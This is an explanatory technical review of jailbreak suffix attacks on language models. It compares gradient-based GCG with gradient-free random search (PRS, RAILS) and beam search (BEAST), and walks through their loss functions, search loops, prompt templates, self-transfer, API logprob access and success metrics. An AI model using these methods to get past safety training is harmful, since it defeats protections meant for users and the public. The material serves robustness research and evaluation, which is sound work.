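# Jailbreak suffix search without gradients: random search and beam search compared with gradient-guided attacks

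## How suffix attacks work and what access they need

A jailbreak suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker appends to a harmful request so that a safety-trained language model answers it instead of refusing. A program usually finds the string by repeated trial, and the result is often gibberish. The best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses derivatives computed inside the model, so the attacker needs a copy of the model's weights. Random search and beam search need only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, which some companies return through their programming interfaces (APIs). In several studies, these searches did as well as GCG or better. If that holds up, the derivatives are less useful than their central place in GCG suggests, and an API that returns probabilities gives an attacker much of what the weights would.

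### Tokens, probabilities and refusals

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Llama 2, an open model from Meta that many of these studies attack, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To write a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

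A logprob is the natural logarithm of such a probability. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, a probability of 0.5 about −0.69, and a probability of 0.001 about −6.9. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

Training a model only to predict text does not specifically teach it to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore add refusal training, which *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes as a fine-tuning phase that steers the model towards replies humans judge safe and towards refusing harmful requests. This training makes openings such as "I cannot" likely after a harmful request and openings such as "Sure" very unlikely. However, the model may still be able to write what would have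 followed "Sure", and suffix attacks exploit that ability.

### The target string and the loss

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG and the setup that most later work uses. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and alters only the suffix after it. Ideally the search would maximise the probability of getting any harmful answer, but there are far too many possible answers to add up. Zou and colleagues instead chose a target string for the start of the reply, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They expected that a model that began this way would usually continue. The target includes the restatement because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely, without helping the attacker.

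The loss measures how far the model is from producing the target string. For a suffix x and target tokens t₁, t₂ and so on,

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | prompt, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the negative logprob of one target token, given the prompt, the suffix and the target tokens before it, whether or not the model would have generated those earlier tokens itself.

In an example with invented probabilities, the target string has two tokens, "Sure" and a comma. With the starting suffix, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001, and gives the comma 0.8 once "Sure" is in place. The loss is 6.91 + 0.22 = 7.13. A changed suffix raises the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.9, which lowers the loss to 1.61 + 0.11 = 1.72 and raises the chance of sampling both tokens from 0.0008 to 0.18. If "I" still has a probability of 0.5 at the first position, though, greedy decoding will open the reply with "I",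 and the model will probably go on to refuse. The search has to continue, but the lower loss shows progress that the text of the reply would not.

Other attacks use slightly different objectives. Prompt plus random search (PRS), by Andriushchenko and colleagues, scores only the first token of the reply, typically "Sure", and relies on a long hand-written template around the request to elicit the rest. BEAST, the beam-search attack in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), minimises the perplexity of the target string, which is the exponential of the average loss per target token. For a fixed target string, perplexity and loss rank suffixes identically.

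### One iteration of GCG

The simplest way to improve a suffix is to try every single-token replacement and keep the best. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each change would take about 640,000 runs of the model. GCG uses the token gradient to cut this to 512 runs. With the default settings of Zou and colleagues, one iteration goes as follows.

1. Compute the token gradient. The program runs the model forwards on the request, the current suffix and the target string, and then runs the calculation backwards to get derivatives of the loss. At each of the 20 positions this yields one number per vocabulary token, an estimate of how putting that token there would change the loss.
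2. Make the shortlists. At each position the program keeps the 256 tokens whose gradient values promise the largest fall in the loss. That leaves 5,120 possible replacements.
3. Draw 512 candidates. Each candidate is a copy of the current suffix with one position, chosen at random, refilled with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and compute the true loss of each.
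5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The usual run repeats this 500 times, though *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 steps. In the published algorithm, the winning candidate replaces the current suffix even when its loss is higher, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. PRS, by contrast, accepts a change only if it improves the score.

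The token gradient is used only to build the shortlists. It is an estimate, but the program makes the final choice in each iteration using losses it has measured. If the shortlist at every position were the entire vocabulary, computing the gradient would be unnecessary and the attack would become a form of random search. Comparing the two methods can therefore isolate what the gradient contributes.

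Measuring candidates takes most of the computing time. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass for the gradient, but 512 forward passes for the candidates, according to Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. They timed a step at about 9 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with one Nvidia A100 processor. At that rate, a full run of 500 steps, which scores 256,000 candidates, takes well over an hour. Published timings vary widely. For models of that size on the same kind of processor, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report 20 minutes per suffix in *HarmBench*, while Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) report two to four hours in *PAL*. Dropping the gradient would save memory but little time per step. The larger gain is that the attacker would no longer need the model's weights.

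### Three levels of access

An attacker can have one of three levels of access to a model, and Andriushchenko and colleagues group the targets in their results table in much the same way.

| Access | What the attacker can obtain | Suffix attacks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weight access | The parameters, and so gradients and all probabilities | GCG, and every attack below |
| Logprob access | Probabilities of output tokens | Random search (PRS, RAILS), beam search (BEAST), PAL |
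| Text-only access | Replies | Suffixes found on another model and reused |

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes RAILS, a random local search that uses neither gradients nor a hand-written template. BEAST needs slightly more logprob access than the other methods. Like them, it scores candidates by the probability of the target string, but it also draws its suffix tokens from the model's predictions of how the user's text might continue. An interface that reports probabilities only for the reply does not provide those predictions.

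PAL sits between the top two rows. Sitawarin and colleagues computed gradients on a surrogate, an open model standing in for the closed target, and used them to propose candidate suffixes. They then scored the most promising candidates with logprobs from the target's API, so the attacker needs the surrogate's weights but not the target's.

An attacker who sees only the model's text can't compute a loss to guide the search. They can instead build a suffix on an open model and hope it transfers, or use a method other than suffix search, such as having a second language model reword the request. Some APIs also allow prefilling, where the user writes the first words of the reply. Claude models expose no logprobs, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefilling against most of the ones they tested.

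These levels are usually called white-box, grey-box and black-box, but papers disagree about where logprobs belong. A survey of prompt attacks, *SoK* (2025), uses "black-box" only for access limited to inputs and outputs, and puts log probabilities under "gray-box". Nurlanov and colleagues likewise call their setting gray-box. Sitawarin and colleagues call PAL a black-box attack, although it relies on the API's logprobs, while *May I have your Attention?* (2025) lists both PAL and BEAST as grey-box. An attack described as "black-box" in an abstract may therefore not work through an ordinary chat window.

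### How researchers count success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. It depends on the requests, the judge, and how many tries the attacker gets.

Most studies of suffix search draw their requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG. They describe 500 harmful strings to reproduce word for word and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions, though later researchers count 520 behaviours. Many of these are repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions, and many researchers now use a subset of 50 chosen to avoid duplicates. HarmBench, released by Mazeika and colleagues, is broader, with 400 text-only behaviours and 110 that involve images. They reserved 410 of the 510 for testing and forbade tuning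 attacks or defences on those.

The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases, and an attack counts as a success if the reply contains none of them. This rule can count an incoherent reply as a success, and it counts a compliant reply that includes a listed phrase as a failure. The lists also differ between papers. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) includes the bare word "illegal" in its list, so a reply that explains a crime in detail and calls it illegal would count as a refusal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a list of 18 phrases without that word. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of generated tokens could shift the ASR under phrase matching by up to 30%, and they fixed the number at 512. Phrase matching is still used because it needs almost no compute,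 and *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) has it as the primary measure, alongside a model judge.

Model judges read the request and the reply and give a verdict. Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies from 1 to 10 and accepted only a 10. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as a judge and instructed it to count any clear attempt at the behaviour, even one with faulty code, to separate a model's willingness from its competence. By contrast, Souly and colleagues included the quality of the answer in their StrongREJECT score, because an attacker gains nothing from a willing but useless reply. The score is zero for a refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is. Because these judges define success differently, a higher ASR under one does not contradict a lower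 ASR under another.

Researchers usually check automatic scoring against human labels. Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 labels, each the median of five people's ratings, and found that phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HarmBench classifier and their own rubric were each off by about 0.01 on average. The replies they scored came mostly from hand-written tricks and translations, so phrase matching probably overstates the success of suffix attacks too, but it may do so by a different amount. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a shortened GCG against Llama 2 and got an ASR of 34% from phrase matching, 4% from a fine-tuned classifier and 18% from a model following the StrongREJECT criteria.

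The number of tries can matter as much as the judge. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. The standard GCG run submits one suffix and gets one reply. Sadasivan and colleagues sampled five replies per BEAST prompt, and Nurlanov and colleagues let RAILS submit up to 20 suffixes for their main results.

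### Replies that open with the target string and still fail

The loss depends only on the opening of the reply. The probability of the target string is the total probability of every reply that begins with it, including replies in which the model later refuses. For example, a model can write "Sure, here is" and then say that it cannot help.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models and labelled the replies by hand, counting only complete and faithful answers as successes. About 90% of the attacks failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Google's newer Gemma 2 rarely did, but it often began with the target string and then stopped short or changed the subject. One sarcastic reply answered a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice. Attacks with lower loss drew fewer outright refusals but more of these incomplete or off-topic replies,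 so the failure rate hardly changed. When the researchers forced the target string by prefilling, which is what a perfect search would achieve, outright refusals disappeared but the success rate still did not rise much.

An attack can also succeed without producing the exact target string. Sitawarin and colleagues counted by hand 37 successful PAL attacks against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only 6 produced the target string word for word. In the others, the model began with a small variation on the string or went straight into the harmful text. Reaching a lower loss therefore shows that one search optimises better than another, but researchers have to measure separately whether it also extracts harmful answers more often.

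## What a token gradient can and cannot predict

GCG measures the loss of 512 candidates at every step because the token gradient only estimates how each replacement would change the loss. With a more accurate estimate, a search needs fewer candidates, and an attacker without the gradient is at a greater disadvantage.

### The first-order estimate

A language model uses a table to convert each input token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Tokens are discrete, but the loss varies smoothly with the numbers in an embedding, so we can compute its gradient with respect to them.

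Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token now at position i, and eᵥ the embedding of a possible replacement v. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, a vector that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the embedding rises. Extending the current slope in a straight line gives the first-order estimate:

L(eᵥ) ≈ L(eᵢ) + (eᵥ − eᵢ) · g

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In an invented two-dimensional example, the current token's embedding is (1, 0), the replacement's is (0, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, −2). Subtracting the current embedding from the replacement gives (−1, 1), so the estimated change in the loss is (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −2) = −2.5.

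One backward pass gives g for every position in the suffix, and multiplying g by the embedding table then gives the estimates for all 32,000 tokens. *CamoDocs* (2026), a paper on planting misleading documents in the collections that language models search, derives the same formula and notes that exact values would require a forward pass for every token in the vocabulary.

At a given position, eᵢ · g is the same for every replacement, so GCG can leave it out and rank tokens by eᵥ · g alone, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TAO-Attack*. But eᵢ · g does matter for choosing a position, because when it is high, the estimated loss falls for almost any replacement of the current token. GCG instead picks positions at random. Li and colleagues followed GCG for 1,000 iterations and found that the winning candidate usually replaced a token with a positive eᵢ · g. Their attack, MAGIC, changes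 only such tokens, several at a time, and reached an ASR of 74% on Llama 2, against 54% for GCG. That gain reflects both the choice of positions and the larger changes.

Li and colleagues trace the gradient ranking to HotFlip, a 2018 attack that took the replacement with the lowest gradient value. AutoPrompt, from 2020, instead treated the top k tokens as candidates, and GCG extended the candidates to all positions in the suffix. Each revision relied less on the very top of the ranking. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, compares AutoPrompt and GCG at equal compute on making a model output ten random tokens, a task that tests a search method without involving refusals. Averaged over five models, AutoPrompt ended with a loss of 9.24 and GCG with 4.43.

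### Why the estimate goes wrong

A token gradient gives a linear estimate of the loss, which is reliable only near the current embedding. Replacing a token moves the embedding from one row of the embedding table to another, and the slope of the loss can change size or even sign along the way. Xu and colleagues bound the error by assuming that the slope changes no faster than some rate M. The true loss can then exceed the estimate by at most (M/2)d², where d is the distance between the two embeddings, so doubling the distance quadruples the possible error. Without a value of M for a real model, the bound doesn't show how large the error could be.

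The gradient also estimates the effect of each replacement with every other token held fixed. Two tokens, such as the two halves of a word, may lower the loss only when they appear together. Inserting either one alone may raise the loss, so both estimates can be unfavourable even though making both replacements would help. Accepting one replacement also makes the estimates at all the other positions out of date, and GCG computes a new gradient at each iteration.

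People who build on GCG acknowledge these errors. Zhao and colleagues call the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation of the resulting loss". *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) treats the gap between gradients and the real effects of replacing tokens as the main obstacle for this kind of attack. If the gradient were accurate, a shortlist of one token would be enough, but GCG keeps 256 per position.

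The tokens with the largest predicted improvement are sometimes poor choices. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes a search for pairs of tokens that a model represents with a chosen degree of similarity. In the model's earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients, which predict the largest improvement, did not reliably lower the loss. The researchers suspected that the steps were too large, so they excluded tokens whose gradients were more negative than a set limit. When a step lowered the loss too little, they rejected it and cut the limit to a fifth of its value.

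### Large steps and well-aligned steps

Xu and colleagues make a more specific criticism of GCG's ranking, that it can place a token highly because it is far from the current one, even if it lies in a poor direction. The predicted fall in the loss is the product of the gradient's length, the step's length and the cosine of the angle between the step and the downhill direction, so a long step can make up for a poor angle.

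In another invented example, the gradient has length 2. Token A is at distance 3 with a cosine of 0.3, so its predicted fall in loss is 1.8. Token B is at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.8, so its predicted fall is 1.6. GCG ranks A first. But if M is 1, the error can reach 4.5 for A and only 0.5 for B. Choosing B then lowers the loss by at least 1.1, while choosing A could raise it by up to 2.7.

TAO-Attack keeps the 256 tokens with the highest cosine at each position, then samples from them, favouring those with larger predicted falls in loss. On Llama 2, this ranking raised GCG's ASR from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of iterations from 702 to 620. The ASR stayed at 55% in a control that used the new sampling rule with the old ranking. The new ranking also raised the ASR of I-GCG, an improved GCG by Jia and colleagues, from 65% to 75%. All these rates are multiples of 5%, which would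 fit a test set of 20 requests, so each of these gains may amount to two requests. Adding a loss that also penalises refusals to the new ranking had a larger effect, raising TAO-Attack's ASR from 65% to 100%.

The random-token benchmark in *Claudini* tests the new TAO ranking without the new loss. With default settings, the TAO ranking averaged a loss of 3.26, compared with 4.43 for GCG. The researchers then gave each attack 100 rounds of automatic tuning on one model, and GCG averaged 3.26 while the TAO ranking averaged 3.46. The criticism of GCG's ranking seems sound, but tuning GCG's settings lowered its loss by about as much as switching to the TAO ranking did.

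Correcting the gradient itself has worked better. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples* changes how the gradient passes back through the model, using techniques from attacks on image classifiers. In the same benchmark, its attack averaged 3.43 before tuning and 2.51 afterwards, the lowest of any tuned published method. This suggests that GCG's usual gradient leaves useful information unused.

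### How well the estimates match measured changes

A straightforward test of the gradient's accuracy is to compute the estimated and true changes in loss for a set of token replacements and report the correlation. GCG already computes both numbers for 512 candidates at every step, so the test would add almost no computation. The closest published comparison comes from a task other than jailbreaking.

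In *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training*, Renard, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model fill gaps in 128 stories, with eight attempts per story and eight tokens per attempt. The score was the log-probability of the filling and of the text after it. They then compared four ways of choosing up to 128 single-token replacements:

- at random
- by the model's own probability for the token
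- by the first-order estimate
- by the first-order estimate, among tokens with a probability of at least 0.0001

Random replacements brought no improvement. The fourth rule performed best at every budget, and with 128 replacements it beat the next best by about 2 units of log-probability, which makes the text roughly seven times as probable. It also beat choosing the most probable tokens, so the gradient apparently added information that the probabilities lacked. Renard and colleagues did not test random choice among the plausible tokens, which would have been a cleaner comparison.

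Their random baseline also had a disadvantage that it would not have in a jailbreak. The score included the probability of the filling itself, so an arbitrary token almost always made it worse. GCG's loss does not penalize unnatural suffixes, so random replacements should help more often there.

### Gradients predicted from a forward pass

If GCG needs only a rough ranking, a rough gradient should be enough. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* by fitting a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the model's hidden state, the internal vectors computed partway through a forward pass. For the HarmBench tests, they ran ordinary GCG on 80 requests, recorded the suffixes it passed through, and made variants by changing one token at random, which gave 16,640 training examples. They then replaced the true gradient in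 GCG with the predicted one and left the scoring of candidates unchanged.

On the 320 test requests, the two versions did about equally well. With the true gradient, the ASR was 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 17.2% on Llama 2. With the predicted gradient, it was 50.9% and 19.4%, and both differences are well within the margin of error. These were short runs of 25 steps, with a ten-token suffix and a shortlist of 64 tokens per position.

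The researchers also tried a random baseline, which reached 5.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama 2. This baseline drew one random suffix for each request and did no searching, so the results show that an arbitrary suffix rarely works, but not whether GCG needs a gradient. Testing that would require proposing random replacements and still keeping the one with the lowest measured loss. Ciosek and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote.

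There are two possible explanations. The predicted gradient may retain most of what is useful in the true one, or choosing candidates by their measured loss may make the quality of the proposals nearly irrelevant. A second set of experiments in the same paper gives some support to the second explanation. In these, the attack moved the request's embeddings directly along the gradient, with no candidates to choose between. After ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, it succeeded on 72.1% of requests with the true gradient and 18.7% with the predicted one. The researchers trained separate predictors for the two kinds of attack, so the comparison is loose. Still, replacing the true gradient greatly reduced the success rate when the attack followed the gradient directly, but had no detectable harmful effect when the attack checked each proposal.

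Gradient prediction doesn't help someone attacking a model through an API, because fitting the regression requires true gradients from the target model and using it requires the model's hidden states.

### When a shortlist beats guessing

GCG's shortlists hold only 0.8% of the 640,000 possible single-token replacements. How much this narrowing helps depends on how common useful replacements are.

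Suppose that a share q of all replacements would lower the loss. If the program draws B of them at random, the chance of finding at least one that helps is

1 − (1 − q)ᴮ

The table below applies this with B = 512. The values of q are invented for illustration, as is the last column's assumption that useful replacements are ten times as common in the gradient's shortlist as in the whole vocabulary.

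| Share that helps (q) | Useful replacements among 640,000 | Chance of finding one at random | Chance with a shortlist ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,400 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 640 | 40% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 64 | 5% | 40% |

Random search finds an improvement at nearly every step when one replacement in a hundred helps, so the gradient adds little. When only one in ten thousand helps, random search needs about 20 steps per improvement, while the richer shortlist needs two or three. The calculation counts every improvement equally, regardless of size. A good shortlist could also contain larger improvements, which would give it an advantage even in the top row.

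The share of useful replacements probably falls during a run. Almost any change can improve an arbitrary starting suffix, but few single replacements will improve a suffix that has already been improved hundreds of times. The gradient should therefore be most valuable late in the search, but it may also be least reliable then. When the slope is close to zero, curvature accounts for most of the change in the loss, and Xu and colleagues note that a gradient of exactly zero gives no guidance.

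An attacker who has the model's weights needs very little compute to obtain a gradient. *Claudini* uses a standard estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter and token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass, which makes a backward pass equivalent to two forward passes. For GCG, this estimate is if anything too high, because it includes derivatives for the model's weights, which the attack does not need. One GCG step then takes as much compute as 515 forward passes: 512 for the candidates, one for the gradient's forward pass and two for its backward pass. The gradient therefore accounts for 0.6% of the arithmetic. Dropping it would free enough compute to test three more candidates, so even a weak gradient is worth computing unless it steers the search away from good replacements.

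Memory is a bigger problem. A program that runs only a forward pass can discard most intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them, but it has to keep them if a backward pass will follow.

Running time does not always match this arithmetic. Ciosek and colleagues produced suffixes 1.5 to 3 times as fast by replacing the backward pass with a prediction. By the count above, even a 1.5-fold gain would mean that each step tested only about three candidates. More likely, the backward pass took up a larger share of the running time on their hardware than of the arithmetic, for instance because processors handle large batches of candidates very efficiently.

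For an attacker with only logprob access, the amount of computation hardly matters, since the API provider runs the model. But without the gradient, the attacker needs more queries. If useful replacements are ten times as common in a gradient-based shortlist as in a random sample, random search can compensate by testing about ten times as many candidates.

### Why a gradient-free win need not mean masked gradients

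In research on image classifiers, a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one is a sign that a defence has probably made the gradient useless, for example by rounding the input or adding a random step. The attacker changes pixel values by tiny amounts, and the first-order estimate should be accurate over such short distances. An attack that uses this estimate has more information than one that can only query the model, so it should do at least as well. When a defence makes the gradient useless, the harmful inputs still exist, but the gradient no longer helps the attacker find them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned that such masked, or obfuscated, gradients give a false sense of security.

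That inference depends on the steps being small, but token replacements are large, so a gradient can give the correct slope and still rank replacements badly. GCG also tries only the replacements on its shortlists, so a misleading gradient can exclude ones that random search could try. Using gradients as GCG does can therefore make an attacker worse off, although access to them can't, because an attacker with the weights could always switch to random search.

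Ciosek and colleagues' experiments on embeddings help separate these two explanations, because an attacker can take small steps in embedding space. With true gradients, going from one step to ten raised the ASR from 24.5% to 72.1% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 18.6% to 49.3% on Llama 2, and from 12.6% to 35.6% on the newer Qwen3-4B. If the gradients were masked, extra steps would not normally help this much. GCG, limited to real tokens and a short suffix, reached only 49.4%, 17.2% and 5.0% on the same three models. The attacks differ in more than step size, since the embedding attack can alter the embeddings of the request itself. But the gradients clearly carry usable information about small changes, and at least part of GCG's difficulty probably comes from the jump between tokens.

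A defence could still mask a language model's gradients, for example by randomly rewording each prompt before it reaches the model, but random search beating GCG is not enough to show that this has happened. As with image models, a gradient attack may fail because the search missed a working input, even though one exists. A low ASR under GCG is therefore weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

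## Random search with a prompt template: results on open models

Andriushchenko and colleagues report that prompt plus random search (PRS) had an attack success rate of 100% on ten open models, including one trained to resist GCG. PRS doesn't compute gradients, but it has two advantages over a standard GCG run: a hand-written template around the request and, for some models, a starting suffix that has already worked on another request. Much of its success could come from these advantages rather than from the search.

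### From image attacks to suffixes

Rastrigin introduced random search in 1963 as a way to optimise a function without derivatives. The program proposes a random change to its current solution, keeps the change if the loss falls, and otherwise discards it and proposes another. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a paper on fooling image classifiers by altering a small part of a picture, defines one step roughly as follows:

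δ ~ D(x), then x_next = whichever of x and x + δ has the lower loss

Here x is the current solution and δ is the proposed change, which the program draws from the distribution D. The choice of D matters a great deal because changes of the wrong size or kind rarely help. Constraints are easy to handle, since the program only has to propose changes that satisfy them, whereas a gradient method needs a continuous space to move through. Random search therefore suits text, because every proposal is a sequence of real tokens and the program measures its effect instead of predicting it from a gradient.

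*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) had already used random search to make image classifiers mislabel pictures. At each step, the program recolours a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if the classifier's score for the correct label falls relative to the highest score for a wrong label. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so later changes are smaller. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the previous best attack of its kind. It also beat some attacks that used gradients.

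In 2023 Andriushchenko tried random search on GPT-4 and described it in a note. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) cite the note in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* as "Adversarial attacks on GPT-4 via simple random search". According to a short summary, *Adversarial Attacks on GPT-4*, the program appended a suffix to a harmful request, repeatedly changed the suffix, and kept the changes that made a reply starting with "Sure" more likely. PRS uses the same loop. Andriushchenko and colleagues released the full attack in 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

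### The search loop

For each harmful request, PRS works as follows.

1. Put the request into the template, append a suffix of 25 tokens, and read the logprob of "Sure" as the first token of the reply.
2. Choose a random place in the suffix and replace a few adjacent tokens with random ones.
3. Run the model on the changed prompt and read the logprob again.
4. Keep the new suffix if the logprob has risen. Otherwise go back to the old one.
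5. Repeat for up to 10,000 iterations. If the attack still fails, restart the search, up to ten times.

Suppose "Sure" starts with a probability of 0.00001, a logprob of −11.5. If a change to the suffix raises the probability to 0.00003, a logprob of −10.4, the program keeps it. If the next change lowers the probability to 0.00002, the program discards it, even though that is still higher than the starting probability.

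PRS tests one candidate per iteration, compared with 512 for GCG. Even with ten full restarts, PRS tests 100,000 candidates per request, fewer than the 256,000 in a standard 500-step GCG run. So PRS does not succeed by testing more candidates, although each one takes more computation because the template makes the prompt longer.

The loop also tries at most 1.25% of the possible single-token replacements in 10,000 random draws, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 800,000 replacements in a 25-token suffix. If a successful run needed 100 improvements (an invented but plausible number), one random change in a hundred would have to help on average. When useful changes are that common, a gradient-based shortlist adds little. The success of PRS therefore suggests that useful changes are not especially rare with the template in place.

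Replacing several adjacent tokens at once lets the search find pairs that help only in combination, which a token gradient can miss. But a larger random change is more likely to break a part of the suffix that already works.

The details of the loop seem flexible. The attack in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) also maximised the logprob of "Sure", but it went through the suffix positions in order rather than at random. It used a 40-token suffix, a different prompt and 512 candidates, the same number that GCG tests per step.

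Because PRS scores only the first token, the attacker needs just one probability from each query. An API can therefore support the attack by returning logprobs for the start of the reply, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used PRS on GPT models this way. The drawback is that the score does not measure what follows "Sure". Hayase and colleagues point out that PRS, unlike their own attack, does not aim to make a model output an exact harmful string.

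### What the template contributes

The template is a long passage of instructions with a place for the harmful request, so an attacker can reuse it for every request. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote it by hand and sometimes adapted it to the target model.

The template probably helps in two ways. It can raise the probability of "Sure" before the search begins, so the suffix doesn't have to raise it as much. It can also keep the model answering the request after that first word. This matters because a reply can begin with the target string and still fail, as Zhu and colleagues found with GCG. A suffix that only had to produce "Sure" would have the same problem unless the prompt also included an instruction to answer in full.

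The template also relies on human knowledge. Someone had to work out what kind of prompt these models respond to, and the number of queries does not include that work. An attack that starts from a plain request has to find everything through search. RAILS, the 2026 attack by Nurlanov and colleagues, removes the template for this reason.

### Starting from a suffix that worked

The starting point matters in random search because the search accepts only improvements. If the first suffix is far from any that works, the search may use up its iterations on small gains or get stuck where no change it tries helps.

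For harder requests, Andriushchenko and colleagues use self-transfer. They first search for a suffix that works on an easier request, then use it as the starting suffix for harder requests against the same model. This differs from the usual transfer attack, in which the attacker finds a suffix on one model and uses it on another.

Self-transfer can work because a suffix does not have to be specific to one request. If a suffix weakens the model's general tendency to refuse, it will already be partly effective on the next request, so the search only has to adjust it. Sometimes it may work unchanged. A success rate alone does not show how much of the result comes from the borrowed suffix and how much from further search.

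Hayase and colleagues found a similarly large effect of the starting point in a different attack, which tried to make a version of GPT-3.5 output exact harmful strings. When they started with a prompt that repeated the target string, the model reproduced 161 of 574 strings (28%) before any search. When they started with random tokens instead, the full search succeeded on only two of the first 20 strings.

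### The ablation

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested PRS on 50 requests from AdvBench and counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 scored it 10 out of 10. They added the parts of the attack one at a time.

| Model | Template alone | Template and random search | With self-transfer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |

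The text of the paper gives 48% for Llama-2-7B with random search, not 50%, a difference of one request.

Random search made the clearest difference on Llama-3-8B. The template alone never succeeded, but adding random search broke the model on all 50 requests without reusing an existing suffix. The effect was also large on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, where the search added 32 successes out of 50 requests.

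On Llama-2-7B, though, random search from an ordinary start succeeded on only about half the requests, and self-transfer accounts for the rest. The search still matters, since it also had to find the first working suffix, but the 100% figure applies to an attacker who has already broken the model on easier requests.

All three settings include the template, so the table cannot show how well random search would do without it. The search might still succeed, but more slowly, or the model might say "Sure" and then refuse. The effects of the template and the search could also depend on each other, in which case neither would account for a fixed share of the result.

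Fifty requests are enough to show differences this large, but not to show that the attack always works. Even with 50 successes out of 50, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 93%. The interval also applies only to similar requests, not to harder ones outside AdvBench.

Restarts also raise the success rate, so a rate measured with up to ten restarts is not comparable with the rate of an attack that runs once. The higher rate is a reasonable measure of risk, because an attacker with enough queries can restart as often as they like, but it is a poor measure of how well a single search optimises.

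### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues released a model called R2D2 along with HarmBench. They fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests while GCG searched for suffixes that would make it comply. R2D2 resisted GCG better than any earlier model, so it is a useful test of whether that resistance extends to a search without gradients.

With the standard PRS template alone, Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on 8% of requests (four) against this model. Adding random search and self-transfer raised this only to 12% (six), whereas the same combination had reached 100% on Llama-2-7B.

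This result suggests that R2D2's training made working suffixes rarer or harder to reach, at least for prompts built on that template. If the training had only made the gradient misleading and left working suffixes easy to find, random search should have found them.

The researchers then replaced the template with an in-context prompt, which shows the model an example before making the request. This prompt worked on 90% of requests without search, and random search on a suffix raised the rate to 100%.

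R2D2 resisted the kind of attack it saw in training but was easy to break with a different form of prompt. Random search made the attack succeed on only two more requests with the first template and five more with the second, while changing the prompt added 41. The 100% ASR on R2D2 is therefore strong evidence that adversarial training against suffixes leaves other weaknesses, but it is only weak evidence of how powerful random search is.

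The R2D2 result also shows why Andriushchenko and colleagues call their attacks adaptive. With only the standard template and search, R2D2 would have seemed quite robust. They found otherwise by looking at how the model responded and choosing another prompt. A real attacker could plausibly do the same, but this makes "PRS" less of a fixed algorithm than GCG, and results on different models may reflect different amounts of human effort.

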